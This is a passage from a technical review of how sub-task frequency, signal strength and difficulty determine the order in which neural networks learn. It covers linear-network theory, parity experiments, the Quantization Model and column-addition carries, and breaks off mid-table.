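*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives this S-curve for networks with full weight matrices. A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear operations between them. It can compute only what a single layer can, but it learns differently. The derivation uses the singular value decomposition, which splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate modes. Each mode links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs, and its singular value measures the strength of the link. Each mode follows its own S-curve, and its learning time is inversely proportional to its singular value, apart from a logarithmic factor.

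The exact solution requires special starting weights that keep the modes from interacting. When training starts from ordinary small random weights, the modes compete for the hidden units, but the simulated curves still came close to the formula. A nonlinear (tanh) network also followed the formula fairly well on 32 input patterns, though the researchers expect this to depend on the problem.

*Learning hierarchical category structure in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives the half-learning time in the form used above, without p, and adds the length of the rapid rise, which is 2/s in the same units. Smaller starting weights lengthen the half-learning time but not the rise. For s = 1 and p = 1, reducing the starting value from 0.01 to one millionth increases the half-learning time from 2.3 to 6.9, while the rise still takes 2. The paper also reports a proof that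 a network without a hidden layer cannot show such rapid rises.

Frequency is hard to see in these results because they assume whitened inputs, which are rescaled so that every input direction varies equally and independently. Without whitening, a sub-task with its own input has an input correlation of p and an input–output correlation of ps, and the two-layer equation becomes da/dt = 2a(ps − pa), as before. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) keeps the two correlations separate in its solution. *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (2025) states the resulting rule for networks in which each input has its own chain of weights. These networks first learn the features with the largest product of the target and the mean squared input. For an input that equals 1 in a share p of cases and 0 otherwise, that product is ps.

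Whitening reduces the effect of frequency because it scales up rare inputs. A sub-task's singular value becomes s√p, so a ninefold difference in frequency gives the common sub-task only a threefold advantage in a two-layer network. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) shows that a one-layer network learns all modes of whitened data at about the same time, so the advantage disappears. The same examples in the same proportions can therefore produce a large effect of frequency or none, depending on how the researcher encodes them.

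The 2018 paper applies the theory to items and their properties, such as canaries that can fly and oaks that have bark. Every item appears equally often in training, but some patterns cover more items than others. The distinction between animals and plants covers the whole data set and has a large singular value, while the distinction between birds and fish covers only the animals, so deep networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

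How many items a pattern covers is only part of what determines its strength. For categories hidden in random noise, Saxe and colleagues define coherence as

coherence = signal-to-noise ratio × (items in the category × features they share)/√(all items × all features)

A network fails to learn any category whose coherence is 1 or less. In their example of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a category of 40 items that share 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it. By the same formula, a category of 100 items that share only 10 features has a coherence of 0.79, so the network never learns it, even though it covers two and a half times as many items.

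The order of the modes can also make a network temporarily worse at a particular case. In the canary example, the network first learns what animals have in common, which raises its estimate that a salmon can fly. The estimate falls once the network separates birds from fish. Gradient descent follows the steepest decrease in the total loss, and the error on individual cases may rise as a result. A one-layer network never makes this kind of error.

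### Utility: which features a network keeps

In the models so far, the network is large enough to learn every sub-task, but Huang and colleagues study a mixture of regression tasks for which it may be too small. Each input is a list of 1,024 random numbers, and each task is to compute certain combinations of them, called features. No two tasks share a feature. The network compresses the input into N numbers, where N is its width, and a separate decoder for each task computes the answer from them. The network can therefore capture at most N features. A feature's eigenvalue, λ, is how much the loss per case on its task falls once the network captures the feature.

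A task's loss is the sum of the eigenvalues of the features the network has not captured. Each task counts in the total loss in proportion to its frequency, so the total is

L = sum of p × λ over all features not captured

The product p × λ is the utility defined earlier, now applied to a single feature. The loss is lowest when the features left out have the smallest utilities, so the best network of width N captures the N features with the highest utilities. This theorem ranks features instead of whole tasks.

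Suppose a common task has p = 0.9 and three features with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01, while a rare task has p = 0.1 and three features with eigenvalues 1, 0.5 and 0.3. The common task's utilities are 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009, and the rare task's are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.03. As the network gets wider, it adds the common task's first feature, the rare task's first, the common task's second, the rare task's second and third, and finally the common task's third. Because the network alternates between the tasks, which one it learns first depends on how much of a task must be learned to count.

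To check the theorem, the team trained networks of many widths on 32 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law, so that a few were very common and most were rare. Training lasted 100,000 steps, and training ten times longer did not reduce the loss further. The loss on each task matched the prediction for several different power laws. In the simplest version, every task had a single feature of the same strength, so the tasks differed only in frequency. The theorem then predicts that a network of width n captures the n most common tasks. The results at 17 widths matched this prediction as closely as the gaps between those widths allowed. Networks of width 32 or more captured even the rarest task, which made up about 0.06% of the examples.

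Frequency alone failed to predict the order in experiments that also varied the tasks' complexity, which the team measures as the number of features needed to account for 90% of a task's signal. Every task in the main experiments had a complexity of 5. Here it ranged from 4 to 7 in one experiment and from 2 to 12 in another, and the most common task was always the simplest and the rarest the most complex. The failure was clearest in the wider range, where it involved the third feature of the most complex task. Simple tasks concentrate their signal in one or two features, so their other features have tiny eigenvalues that even a high frequency cannot make up for. Utility still predicted the losses. Because rarity and complexity always went together, the experiments did not compare a rare, simple task with a common, complex one, which would be a cleaner test of frequency.

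Utility also may not predict the order in which sub-tasks are learned. The theorem describes the best final network of a given width, and the team measured its networks at the end of training. They expect a network to add features in the same order during training, but the two-weight model shows that this need not hold. Utility is the loss removed, which grows with the square of the target s, whereas the speed of the S-curve grows with s. In the table's third row, the rare sub-task has p = 0.1 and s = 5. Its utility is proportional to 0.1 × 25 = 2.5, against 0.9 for the common sub-task with s = 1, but the common one is half learned at time 2.6 and the rare one at 6.2. The orders differ because the theorem assumes that every feature has the best possible decoder at once, while in the two-weight model both layers have to grow from small values.

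### How a narrow network loses a rare feature

Imagine that a network has filled its N places with features of common tasks, and then receives an example of a rare task with one feature of its own. Huang and colleagues calculate what happens if one of the occupied directions turns through a small angle θ towards the rare feature. Call the utility of the common feature in that place μ. The total loss changes by

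change in loss = (μ − p × λ) × sin²θ

where p and λ belong to the rare task. If the rare feature's utility is higher than μ, turning towards it lowers the loss, and gradient descent continues in that direction. If it is lower, the turn raises the loss, and later updates reverse it. The weakest common feature is the easiest to replace, so a rare feature survives only if its utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature in the network.

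In the earlier example, the common task has features with utilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009. A rare feature with a frequency of 0.1 and an eigenvalue of 0.5 has a utility of 0.05. A network of width 2 holds the common features with utilities of 0.9 and 0.09, so the rare feature cannot stay. In a network of width 3, the weakest common feature has a utility of only 0.009, and the rare feature replaces it. If the rare feature's eigenvalue were 1, its utility would be 0.1, which is enough for it to stay even at width 2, with no change in frequency.

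For the single-neuron network described earlier, the paper also calculates how fast common examples undo progress on a rare one. Over G updates on the common task, the neuron's alignment with the rare task is multiplied by about e^(−2ηG), where η is the step size. With a step size of 0.001, about 88% of the alignment survives a gap of 64 updates, but only 8% survives a gap of 1,280.

This suggests that the spacing of rare examples should matter as well as their number. To test this, the team withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then supplied all the missing examples in one batch, which kept the overall frequency the same. Longer gaps made every network worse at the rare task, and the decline was much larger in narrow networks. Wide networks retained enough from each batch to build on it with the next. The team found a similar spacing effect in language-model pretraining.

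The result challenges any explanation that relies only on a sub-task's share of the data, because two mixtures with identical shares can give different outcomes if one spreads the rare cases evenly and the other bunches them together. Random shuffling usually prevents extreme bunching, but a sub-task that occurs once in many thousands of examples still has long gaps between occurrences.

### Why learning comes in steps

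The S-curve has a plateau because the two-weight model starts near a point where both weights are zero. The gradient there is also zero, although the loss is high. This point is a saddle, a zero-gradient point from which the loss falls in some directions but not in others. Gradient descent moves slowly near a saddle, speeds up as it leaves, and may then slow down again near another. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) argues that this sequence explains stepwise learning in many kinds of network.

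Their first result is that the saddles where a wide network's training can stall include the best solutions of all its narrower versions. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has reached its best solution. A wider network can copy that solution, for example by setting its extra units to zero or duplicating the first unit. The gradient is also zero at the copy, and under mild conditions the copy is a saddle, because the extra units could still reduce the loss.

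Paths connect the points where training stalls. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical, and the network behaves as if it had one fewer unit. If training starts near such a path, the network improves as a narrower network would, stalls at that network's best solution, and then brings one or a few more units into use. Repeating this process moves the network from simple solutions to more complex ones.

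Another requirement is that only one part of the solution grows at a time. In linear networks, the data ensures this. Near a saddle, the weights grow exponentially along each mode at a rate set by the mode's singular value, so small differences in rate become large differences in size. By the time the strongest mode reaches full size, the next has grown only to about ε^(1 − r), where ε is the size of the starting weights and r is the next mode's singular value divided by the strongest mode's. With starting weights of 0.001, that is about 0.002 when r is 1/9, but about 0.5 when r is 0.9, in which case the two modes rise almost together.

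Zhang and colleagues simulated three modes whose singular values followed a power law. Making the values more equal shortened the plateaus, and with fully equal values, linear networks learned all three modes at once after a single initial plateau. The researchers varied the singular values directly and did not use labelled sub-tasks with known frequencies. But for sub-tasks with separate inputs, the singular values are the products ps, so the result carries over. Networks should therefore learn sub-tasks with very different frequencies and similar signals one after another, and sub-tasks with similar products together.

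In other networks, the starting weights separate the stages instead. In linear self-attention, a simplified form of the layers that let a transformer relate different parts of its input, units grow roughly according to the equation dv/dt = v², so a small head start grows into a large lead. If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the second has only reached about 0.08 when the first reaches 1. Equal singular values shortened the plateaus in these networks but did not remove them. A staircase-shaped loss curve is therefore weak evidence of a frequency effect, since some networks would produce one even if all sub-tasks were equally common and equally strong.

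Width also affects the two mechanisms differently. Adding units had little effect on linear networks, which already had enough. In linear self-attention, adding units narrowed the gaps between neighbouring starting values and shortened the plateaus. Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus in both kinds of network. With starting weights of intermediate size, the steps became less distinct, but the networks still learned simpler solutions before more complex ones. Linear networks with large starting weights confined to a few directions started away from any saddle, improved immediately and stalled only later.

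The theory does not cover every network. With large random starting weights, training usually avoids the saddles and progress is smooth. Tanh networks align their weights early in training, as linear networks do, but this does not make them behave like narrower networks, so the later stages need not follow. The analysis of training dynamics applies to two-layer networks, and its extension to deep ones is a conjecture supported by simulations.

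### Competition for each update

According to the S-curve formula, a sub-task with a tenth of the frequency takes ten times as long to learn, other things being equal. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) begin with an exception, in which they trained a small network on one common and one rare parity task with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The network made rapid progress on the rare task only after finishing the common one, but then needed much less than ten times as long to learn it. They call this pattern, in which one skill starts as another finishes, the Domino effect.

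Their first model treats each skill as a direction in the space of weights, and the network's skill level is how far it has moved in that direction. With perpendicular directions and plain gradient descent, this is the one-weight model again, and the learning time of the rare skill grew roughly as 1/p. The Domino effect appeared clearly when they switched to sign descent, which moves every weight by the same small distance, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. The common skill has larger gradients, so it determines which way almost every weight moves, and the rare skill has little influence until those gradients fade. As the rare skill became rarer, its learning time levelled off at about twice that of the common skill.

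The Resource model reduces this to one equation per skill. Let u_i be the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn, which falls from 1 to 0. Then

du_i/dt = −η × p_i u_i/(p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2 + … + N0)

How fast each skill is learned depends on its share of the total demand for change. The constant N0 represents the part of each update lost to noise, and η sets the overall speed. Once the common skill is learned, its term disappears from the denominator, so the rare skill's share rises.

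With frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, no waste and η = 1, the common skill is 90% complete at time 1.1 and the rare one at 1.9, so a ninefold difference in frequency produces only a 1.7-fold difference in learning time. If N0 is much larger than the other terms, the denominator is almost constant, and each skill again improves at a rate proportional to its frequency. Liu and colleagues found that smaller batches, noisier gradients and higher learning rates correspond to a larger N0. The same mixture can therefore produce widely or narrowly spaced learning times, depending on the training settings.

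The Domino model is the extreme case, with no waste and huge differences in frequency. The network learns one skill at a time, and each takes the same time t0. Suppose the nth skill has a frequency p proportional to 1/n², so the tenth skill is a hundred times rarer than the first. If learning time is proportional to 1/p, the tenth skill takes a hundred times as long as the first. In the Domino model, the network finishes the tenth skill 10t0 from the start of training, which is only ten times as long as the first took. Common skills come first in both cases, so a researcher would have to measure how the delay grows as a skill becomes rarer to distinguish between them.

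The skills here compete for a share of each update, and a rare skill that loses is learned late. In Huang and colleagues' networks, features compete for a permanent place, so a rare feature that loses is never learned, however long training continues. Neither the Resource model nor the Domino model can place a rare skill ahead of a common one, because every skill has the same loss function and only the frequencies differ. The models describe the timing that follows from a frequency order, but they cannot be used to test whether frequency sets that order.

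### Assumptions that affect the order

Most of these models assume that sub-tasks are independent, so progress on one doesn't affect the others. Composite sub-tasks violate this assumption by definition. Liu and colleagues relaxed it by giving up to 100 skills random directions in a space of only ten dimensions, where they have to overlap. Some skills then improved and later declined, some never developed, and a few ended up worse than random guessing because they opposed more common ones. Which skills suffered depended on how their directions overlapped as well as on frequency. Correlated inputs raise a similar problem in deep linear networks. Solutions exist for some cases, but *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* notes that researchers have paid them little attention.

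Most of these models start with small weights, which represent a network that has not learned any of the sub-tasks. Fine-tuning starts from a trained network, which may already have learned much of some sub-tasks. In the two-weight formula, a rare sub-task is learned first if its initial value a0 is large enough, so a researcher would need to know a0 for every sub-task to predict the order.

The models that multiply frequency by signal also rely on plain gradient descent. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses a different rule, spectral gradient descent, in deep linear networks. Under this rule all modes grow at the same speed, so the weakest reach their targets first. If the sub-tasks have separate inputs and equal targets, the order by singular value under plain gradient descent is also the order by frequency, and switching to spectral gradient descent removes it without changing the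 data.

A linear network can learn only from correlations between inputs and outputs, and some sub-tasks have none. In a parity task on random bits, no single bit is correlated with the answer, so the singular value is zero and a linear network learns nothing, however frequent the task is. Nonlinear networks can learn parities of a few bits, as Liu and colleagues found with parities of three, but the formulas for linear networks don't predict how long this takes.

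## Experiments with synthetic sub-tasks of known frequency

Isolating the effect of frequency requires sub-tasks that differ only in frequency. Parities of a few bits nearly meet this requirement, since all parities of three bits, for example, have the same form, and the experimenter decides how often each one occurs. Linear networks cannot learn parities, so these experiments also test how far the formulas of the solvable models apply to networks that must learn a nonlinear rule.

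### The multitask sparse parity problem

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a problem called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of zeros and ones, made up of control bits and task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and its position shows which sub-task the input belongs to. The task bits are random. Each sub-task has its own fixed subset of the task bits, and the correct answer is 1 if that subset contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise.

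Suppose there are three control bits and six task bits. The hidden subsets are positions 1 and 4 for the first sub-task, 2 and 5 for the second, and 3 and 6 for the third. Take the input

0 1 0 | 1 1 0 1 0 0

The second control bit is 1, so only the task bits in positions 2 and 5 count. They are 1 and 0, which add up to an odd number, so the answer is 1. If the control bits were 1 0 0 instead, positions 1 and 4 would count. Both contain a 1, so the sum would be even and the answer would be 0.

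The network is trained only on inputs and answers, so it has to learn each subset from examples. Learning part of a subset does not help it predict the answer, because the remaining bits are random. The loss on a sub-task therefore stays at chance level until the network has learned the whole subset.

Solving any of these sub-tasks reduces the loss by the same amount per example, so they have equal signal strength as well as equal difficulty. Frequency and the utility measure of Huang and colleagues therefore predict the same order, and if a network learns the more frequent sub-tasks first, that is equally good evidence for both.

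### The Quantization Model and its scaling law

Michaud and colleagues wanted to explain why the average loss of neural networks falls smoothly as they grow or train on more data, although particular abilities often appear suddenly. Their Quantization Model rests on three hypotheses:

1. What a network learns consists of discrete units, called quanta, and at any moment the network has either learned a unit or not.
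2. Some units reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies at which the units are used follow a power law, so a few units are very common and most are rare.

Under the second hypothesis, which is about usefulness, units are learned in order of frequency only if every unit also reduces the loss by the same amount on each example that uses it. The simplest version of the model assumes this.

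To derive the scaling law, number the sub-tasks from the most to the least frequent and let the frequency of sub-task k be

p_k = c × k^(−(1 + a))

Here a is a positive constant, unrelated to the a of the two-weight model, and c makes the frequencies add up to 1. Assume that a network learns a sub-task if the training set contains at least M examples of it. A training set of D examples contains about D × p_k examples of sub-task k, so the last sub-task that the network learns, number n, satisfies D × c × n^(−(1 + a)) = M. Solving for n gives

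n = (cD/M)^(1/(1 + a))

Now let the loss be 1 on each example of an unlearned sub-task and 0 on each example of a learned one. The remaining loss is the combined frequency of all the unlearned sub-tasks, which an integral approximates:

L = p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ≈ (c/a) × n^(−a)

Substituting for n gives L proportional to D^(−a/(1 + a)). This is a smooth power law, even though the network learns each sub-task all at once.

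For example, let a be 0.4 and M be 1,000. A million training examples are then enough to learn about 62 sub-tasks, which leaves 15% of the original loss. Ten million are enough to learn about 320, which leaves 8%. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the number of learned sub-tasks by about five and roughly halves the loss.

The same exponent applies to training steps if the time to learn a sub-task is proportional to 1/p. If network size is the limit and each sub-task takes up a fixed number of weights, n is proportional to the number of weights N, and the loss falls as N^(−a).

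The derivation produces a frequency order because it assumes that every sub-task needs the same number of examples. If sub-task k instead needs M_k examples, the network learns it once D reaches M_k/p_k, so a rare sub-task that needs few examples can be learned before a common one that needs many. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which uses the Quantization Model in proofs about network architectures, lets this number vary between tasks, but its idealised learner still learns the learnable tasks in order of frequency. Work of this kind assumes the frequency order, so it is not evidence that networks follow that order.

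### How well the networks matched the model

Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 500 sub-tasks, each the parity of 3 out of 100 task bits, with a = 0.4. With these settings, the most common sub-task makes up about 35% of the examples and the rarest about 0.006%. A batch of 20,000 examples therefore contains, on average, about 6,900 examples of the most common and one of the rarest. They trained the networks with the Adam optimiser for up to 200,000 steps, and varied the hidden layer from 10 to 500 neurons and the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

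As expected, the loss on each sub-task stayed flat near the level of guessing and then dropped, with the drops coming at different times. The average loss over all sub-tasks declined smoothly. With more data or more neurons, the networks learned more sub-tasks, roughly in order of frequency.

The exponents agreed less well. The team counted a sub-task as learned when its test loss fell below 0.1 bits (guessing gives a loss of 1 bit). Acquisition time scaled as p^(−0.81) instead of the predicted p^(−1), so a sub-task ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn. As a result, the loss fell faster with training steps than predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29. The number of sub-tasks learned from D examples followed the formula, but only when the team included those learned late in training, after the average test loss had passed its minimum. The results for network size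 were noisier, perhaps because the starting weights influence which sub-tasks a small network learns.

The paper's work on language models is much more tentative. Across six models from Pythia, a family of publicly released language models, loss fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083. If the Quantization Model is right, the frequencies of the underlying skills should fall with rank k as k^(−1.083). To look for these skills, the team took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by the similarity of their per-example gradients. The group sizes fell as k^(−1.24), with an uncertainty in the exponent that the researchers put at 0.2 or more. When they tested the method on multitask sparse parity, where the true exponent is −1.4, it gave about −1.1.

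The measured exponent is compatible with the theory, but it is uncertain enough to be compatible with many other theories too. It describes only how common the groups are. The team did not measure when the model learned each group, so the analysis does not test whether the model learned them in order of frequency. The loss on most tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. The theory can accommodate this if most tokens depend on several skills, but the researchers concede that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation.

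### A solvable version

The Quantization Model assumes an order of learning without deriving it from gradient descent. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives the order for multitask sparse parity. It replaces the network with a sum of the correct parity functions, each multiplied by the product of two adjustable weights. Each example belongs to only one sub-task, so the weights for different sub-tasks do not affect each other. Each sub-task then follows the S-curve of the two-weight model at a speed proportional to its frequency p. If the sub-tasks have equal targets and starting values, acquisition time is proportional to 1/p, or k^(1 + a).

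This model has the parity functions built in, whereas a real network has to discover them and so learns more slowly. Nam and colleagues trained a network on one sub-task and found that the model matched it once they slowed the model's learning by a factor of 22. They used the same factor to predict the results for a mixture of five sub-tasks with a = 0.6. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, and each sub-task was the parity of 3 out of 32 task bits. The times and data requirements in the table follow from their formulas.

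| Sub-task | Share of examples | Predicted learning time (first = 1) | Training-set size needed, at 800 examples per sub-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1 | 1,350 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.0 | 4,100 |
| 3 | 10% | 5.8 | 7,800 |
| 4 | 6% | 9.2 | 12,400 |
| 5 | 5% | 13 | 17,700 |

The predictions matched well with when the network began to improve on each sub-task, even though the team had fitted the constant to a different training run. The network took longer than predicted to perfect each sub-task, because several neurons contribute to each parity and some of them learn slowly. A transformer also followed the rule. When a was 0.9, the time it took to start learning the kth sub-task grew as k^1.9, so it took about 21 times as long to start learning the fifth as the first.

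The last column of the table uses a similar calibration for data. About 800 examples were enough for the network to learn a sub-task, whether it trained on that sub-task alone or on the mixture of five. When a sub-task had far fewer examples, the network learned even less of it than the model predicted. Nam and colleagues suspect that the network treats a handful of rare examples as noise in the common sub-tasks. If so, a sub-task may need more examples when it is rare, whereas the Quantization Model assumes a fixed threshold.

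Frequency also influenced which sub-tasks a small network learned. Each sub-task needed about four hidden neurons, and networks with too few neurons for all five usually learned the common ones. In a few runs, however, a network learned a less frequent sub-task instead of a more frequent one. The researchers suggest that the starting weights happened to favour the rarer sub-task. These exceptions show that chance can outweigh frequency even between equally difficult sub-tasks, but they do not refute the strong form of the frequency explanation, because that would require a reproducible reversal.

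### Later tests

The Quantization Model assumes that learning time is proportional to 1/p. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu and colleagues argue that this holds only for plain gradient descent, because Adam partly compensates for small gradients. They retrained networks on multitask sparse parity with several settings of Adam. With the best settings, the loss fell faster than the 1/p assumption predicts but more slowly than their own Domino model predicts. This fits the exponent of 0.81 that Michaud and colleagues measured with Adam, and the closer agreement with 1/p that Nam and colleagues found in a five-sub-task network trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

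In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) repeated the basic experiment with 64 parities of two bits each. The frequency of the kth parity was proportional to 1/k, so the most common occurred 64 times as often as the rarest. They used a network with two hidden layers and trained it with Adam. The rank correlation between frequency and acquisition time was −0.80, where −1 would mean that the network learned the parities exactly in order from most to least common. Two more runs with different starting weights gave −0.77 and −0.71.

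They also reassigned the frequencies, so that different parities became the common ones, and found correlations of −0.71 and −0.63. If the order had come from properties of the particular parities, reassigning the frequencies would have removed the correlation, so this result is direct causal evidence for the weak form of the frequency explanation.

The same results are evidence against the strong form, because frequency did not fully determine the order even among sub-tasks designed to be equally hard. One likely reason is that the 64 parities drew on a pool of only 32 bits. Each bit therefore belonged to four parities on average, and learning one parity could help or hinder learning another. Minniti and colleagues mention shared features like these, as well as differences in how easily the network optimises each sub-task.

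In their theory, the time a network takes to learn a sub-task is proportional to the sub-task's difficulty divided by its frequency, and the difficulty depends on what the network has already learned. Parities of equal size are about equally difficult, so testing the effect of difficulty requires other sub-tasks that vary in difficulty.

### Composite parity

*On the creation of narrow AI* extends multitask sparse parity by allowing more than one control bit to be 1. The answer is then the parity of the corresponding subsets combined. The main experiment had four simple sub-tasks, each the parity of 4 of the 64 task bits, with no overlap between their subsets. The composite sub-task set all four control bits to 1, so its answer was the parity of 16 bits.

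There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Learning the composite directly therefore requires a much larger search than learning one of the four small parities. A network that already computes the small parities only has to combine their results.

The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the five sub-tasks, with 2,000 examples of each per batch, so the composite made up 20% of the data. They trained another 40 on the composite alone, in batches of 2,000. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of the networks trained on the mixture learned the composite, most of them within 200 million. None of the networks trained on the composite alone learned it. Those networks saw at least as many composite examples as the successful ones, and five times as many if the limit of 2 billion covers the whole mixture.

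The network was thus likely to learn the composite sub-task when it made up a fifth of the training data, but consistently failed when it made up all of it. This comparison changes two things at once, however, because a data set of only composite examples contains no examples of the components. A higher share of composite examples might still speed up learning if the components stayed in the data, so the result does not show that frequency itself is harmful. It does show that a sub-task's own frequency can be a poor guide to how much useful training the network receives for it.

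The components probably help partly because a later layer can combine small parities. Networks with two hidden layers learned the composite faster and more often than networks with one, 19 of 40 of which succeeded. Widening the single hidden layer to match the total number of weights did not close the gap, with only 16 of 40 succeeding. But networks with one hidden layer have no later layer to combine the results in, and they still did much better with the components in the data than the networks trained on the composite alone, so the components must also help in some other way. The researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that in many real domains a model can learn a narrow skill from narrow data.

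### When frequency outweighs dependence

The composite experiment compares two extreme mixtures, whereas Minniti and colleagues varied the frequencies gradually, using pairs of sub-tasks in which one builds on the other. The parent sub-task is the parity of two bits. The child's answer is 0 if the parent's answer and a second parity are both 1, and 1 otherwise. The network never receives the parent's answer when computing the child's. The team trained three networks at each setting, each on 16 parents and 32 children, which gave 96 parent–child pairs per setting.

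| Frequency of child relative to parent | Pairs in which the network learned the child first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

When the parent and child were nearly equal in frequency, the networks always learned the simpler parent first, even though it was slightly rarer. This reversal is reproducible, so it refutes the strong form of the frequency explanation. When the child was five times as frequent as the parent, the networks usually learned the child first, despite its extra difficulty. The parent is therefore not a strict prerequisite for the child.

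A separate experiment used 60 sub-tasks arranged over more levels. Acquisition time was proportional to p^(−0.98), and frequency alone explained about 91% of its variation. Each additional level multiplied the time by about 1.14. Depth had a small effect here because the frequencies covered a wide range and each level added little difficulty.

A third run contains a larger reversal. Each of 32 sub-tasks combined a single bit of its own with a parity of three bits shared with seven other sub-tasks. On the sub-task the paper follows in detail, the network had learned the single bit by step 750 but the shared parity only by step 12,550. Eight sub-tasks used the shared parity and only one used the single bit, so the network learned the much rarer component first, plausibly because reading one bit is far easier than finding a parity of three. The paper reports a single run of this setup, to illustrate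 how loss can fall in stages.

### Exceptions to a rule

Learning one sub-task can also undo progress on another. *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (2026) trained networks on a mathematical function in which most inputs follow a rule and the rest are exceptions. When exceptions made up 2.5% of the data, the network's answers to them first moved a good part of the way towards the correct values, then fell back towards the rule and recovered only later. This relapse shrank as exceptions became more common, and almost disappeared when they made up 40% of the data.

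Frequency therefore affected how much early progress the network kept, as well as how fast it learned. If acquisition time is defined as the first crossing of a threshold, very rare exceptions could seem to be learned early. These sub-tasks conflict directly, because the rule gives the wrong answer for every exception, so the result may not apply to rare sub-tasks that merely differ from common ones.

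### Features of unequal difficulty

In the experiments described so far, each example belongs to one sub-task. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report several features of every input. In the simplest case, the input was a string of 32 bits, and the network had one output for the value of a single bit and another for the parity of four other bits. Every example trained the network on both features, so their frequencies were equal.

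The network learned the single bit almost immediately and the parity much later, and the average over ten runs showed the same order. A simple classifier could read the single bit from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so the network had almost nothing left to learn for that sub-task. This result also refutes the strong form, and it shows how large an effect difficulty can have when frequency is constant.

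The researchers mainly wanted to find out how strongly a network represents each feature after learning it, so they measured how much of the variation in a hidden layer's activity they could predict from the feature's value. By the end of training, the network computed both features perfectly, but the single bit accounted for far more of the variation than the parity did. The single bit's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the parity.

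Lampinen and colleagues then trained networks on two easy and two hard features. One feature of each kind was present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The networks again learned all four, but at equal difficulty they represented the rarer feature less strongly. The researchers' explanation is that common features receive more gradient updates, so the network learns them earlier. But they measured strength of representation, which is only indirect evidence about learning time. Prevalence also differs from the frequency of a sub-task, because the network had to report on the rare feature in every example, and always answering "absent" would have been correct 90% of the time.

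To separate the effect of learning order from that of difficulty, the team trained some networks on the parity alone until they mastered it, then added the single bit. This narrowed the gap in representation but did not close it. Part of the remaining gap arose because a network can compute a parity in many ways, such as by representing particular combinations of the four bits. When the researchers counted all patterns in those bits, the gap disappeared, and in some cases slightly reversed, in the networks that had learned the parity first. It remained large in networks trained on both features at once.

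Other training settings and architectures changed or reversed the bias:

- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, led to a slight preference for the hard feature when the team combined a moderate amount of it with Adam and trained to convergence. Earlier in training, the easy feature still dominated, even after the network had learned the hard one well. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the easy feature dominated throughout.
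- ResNets, image networks with shortcut connections that skip layers, represented the shape of an object most strongly, although they learned colour first and shape last. Image networks without these connections favoured colour. When the images contained three objects and each question had only two possible answers, both kinds of network favoured colour and texture over shape.
- Transformers that classified strings of nested brackets showed opposite preferences in different parts of the network. The last layer of the encoder, which processes the input, most strongly represented how deeply the brackets were nested. The last layer of the decoder, which produces the answers, favoured the simplest feature, the type of the first bracket.

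In the ResNets, the strength of representation reversed, but the networks still learned the features from easiest to hardest. A researcher who examined only the finished network and assumed that it had learned the most strongly represented feature first would therefore get the order backwards.

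## Experiments on addition, where the rare cases are also the hard ones

In ordinary addition, arithmetic determines how often each sub-task occurs, whereas the researchers chose the frequencies in the parity experiments. About half of all columns receive a carry, but a carry that travels across several columns is rare. The rare cases also take more steps, so frequency and difficulty predict the same learning order. Networks learn the digits of the answer at different times, even though every question requires all of them.

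### The sub-tasks of column addition

To add 345 + 257, we start with the units column, where 5 + 7 = 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. In the tens column, 4 + 5 = 9, and the carried 1 makes 10, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. In the hundreds column, 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 602.

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) divides this procedure into five sub-tasks. Three concern a single column: adding two digits and keeping only the last digit of the sum, detecting a sum of 10 or more, and detecting a sum of exactly 9. The other two are composite. One is using a carry from the next column to the right, as the tens column does here. The other, called a cascade, is passing a carry through a column that sums to 9, which is how the carry from the units reaches the hundreds.

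Two random digits form 100 equally likely pairs, of which 45 sum to 10 or more, forcing a carry, and 10 sum to exactly 9. The simplest cascade needs a column that sums to 9 next to one that forces a carry, so it occurs in 0.10 × 0.45 = 4.5% of cases. Each further column that the carry passes through makes the cascade ten times rarer.

| Column | No carry arrives | Carry comes from the next column | Carry has passed through one or more 9s |
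|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tens | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Hundreds | 50.5% | 45% | 4.5% |
| Thousands | 50.05% | 45% | 4.95% |

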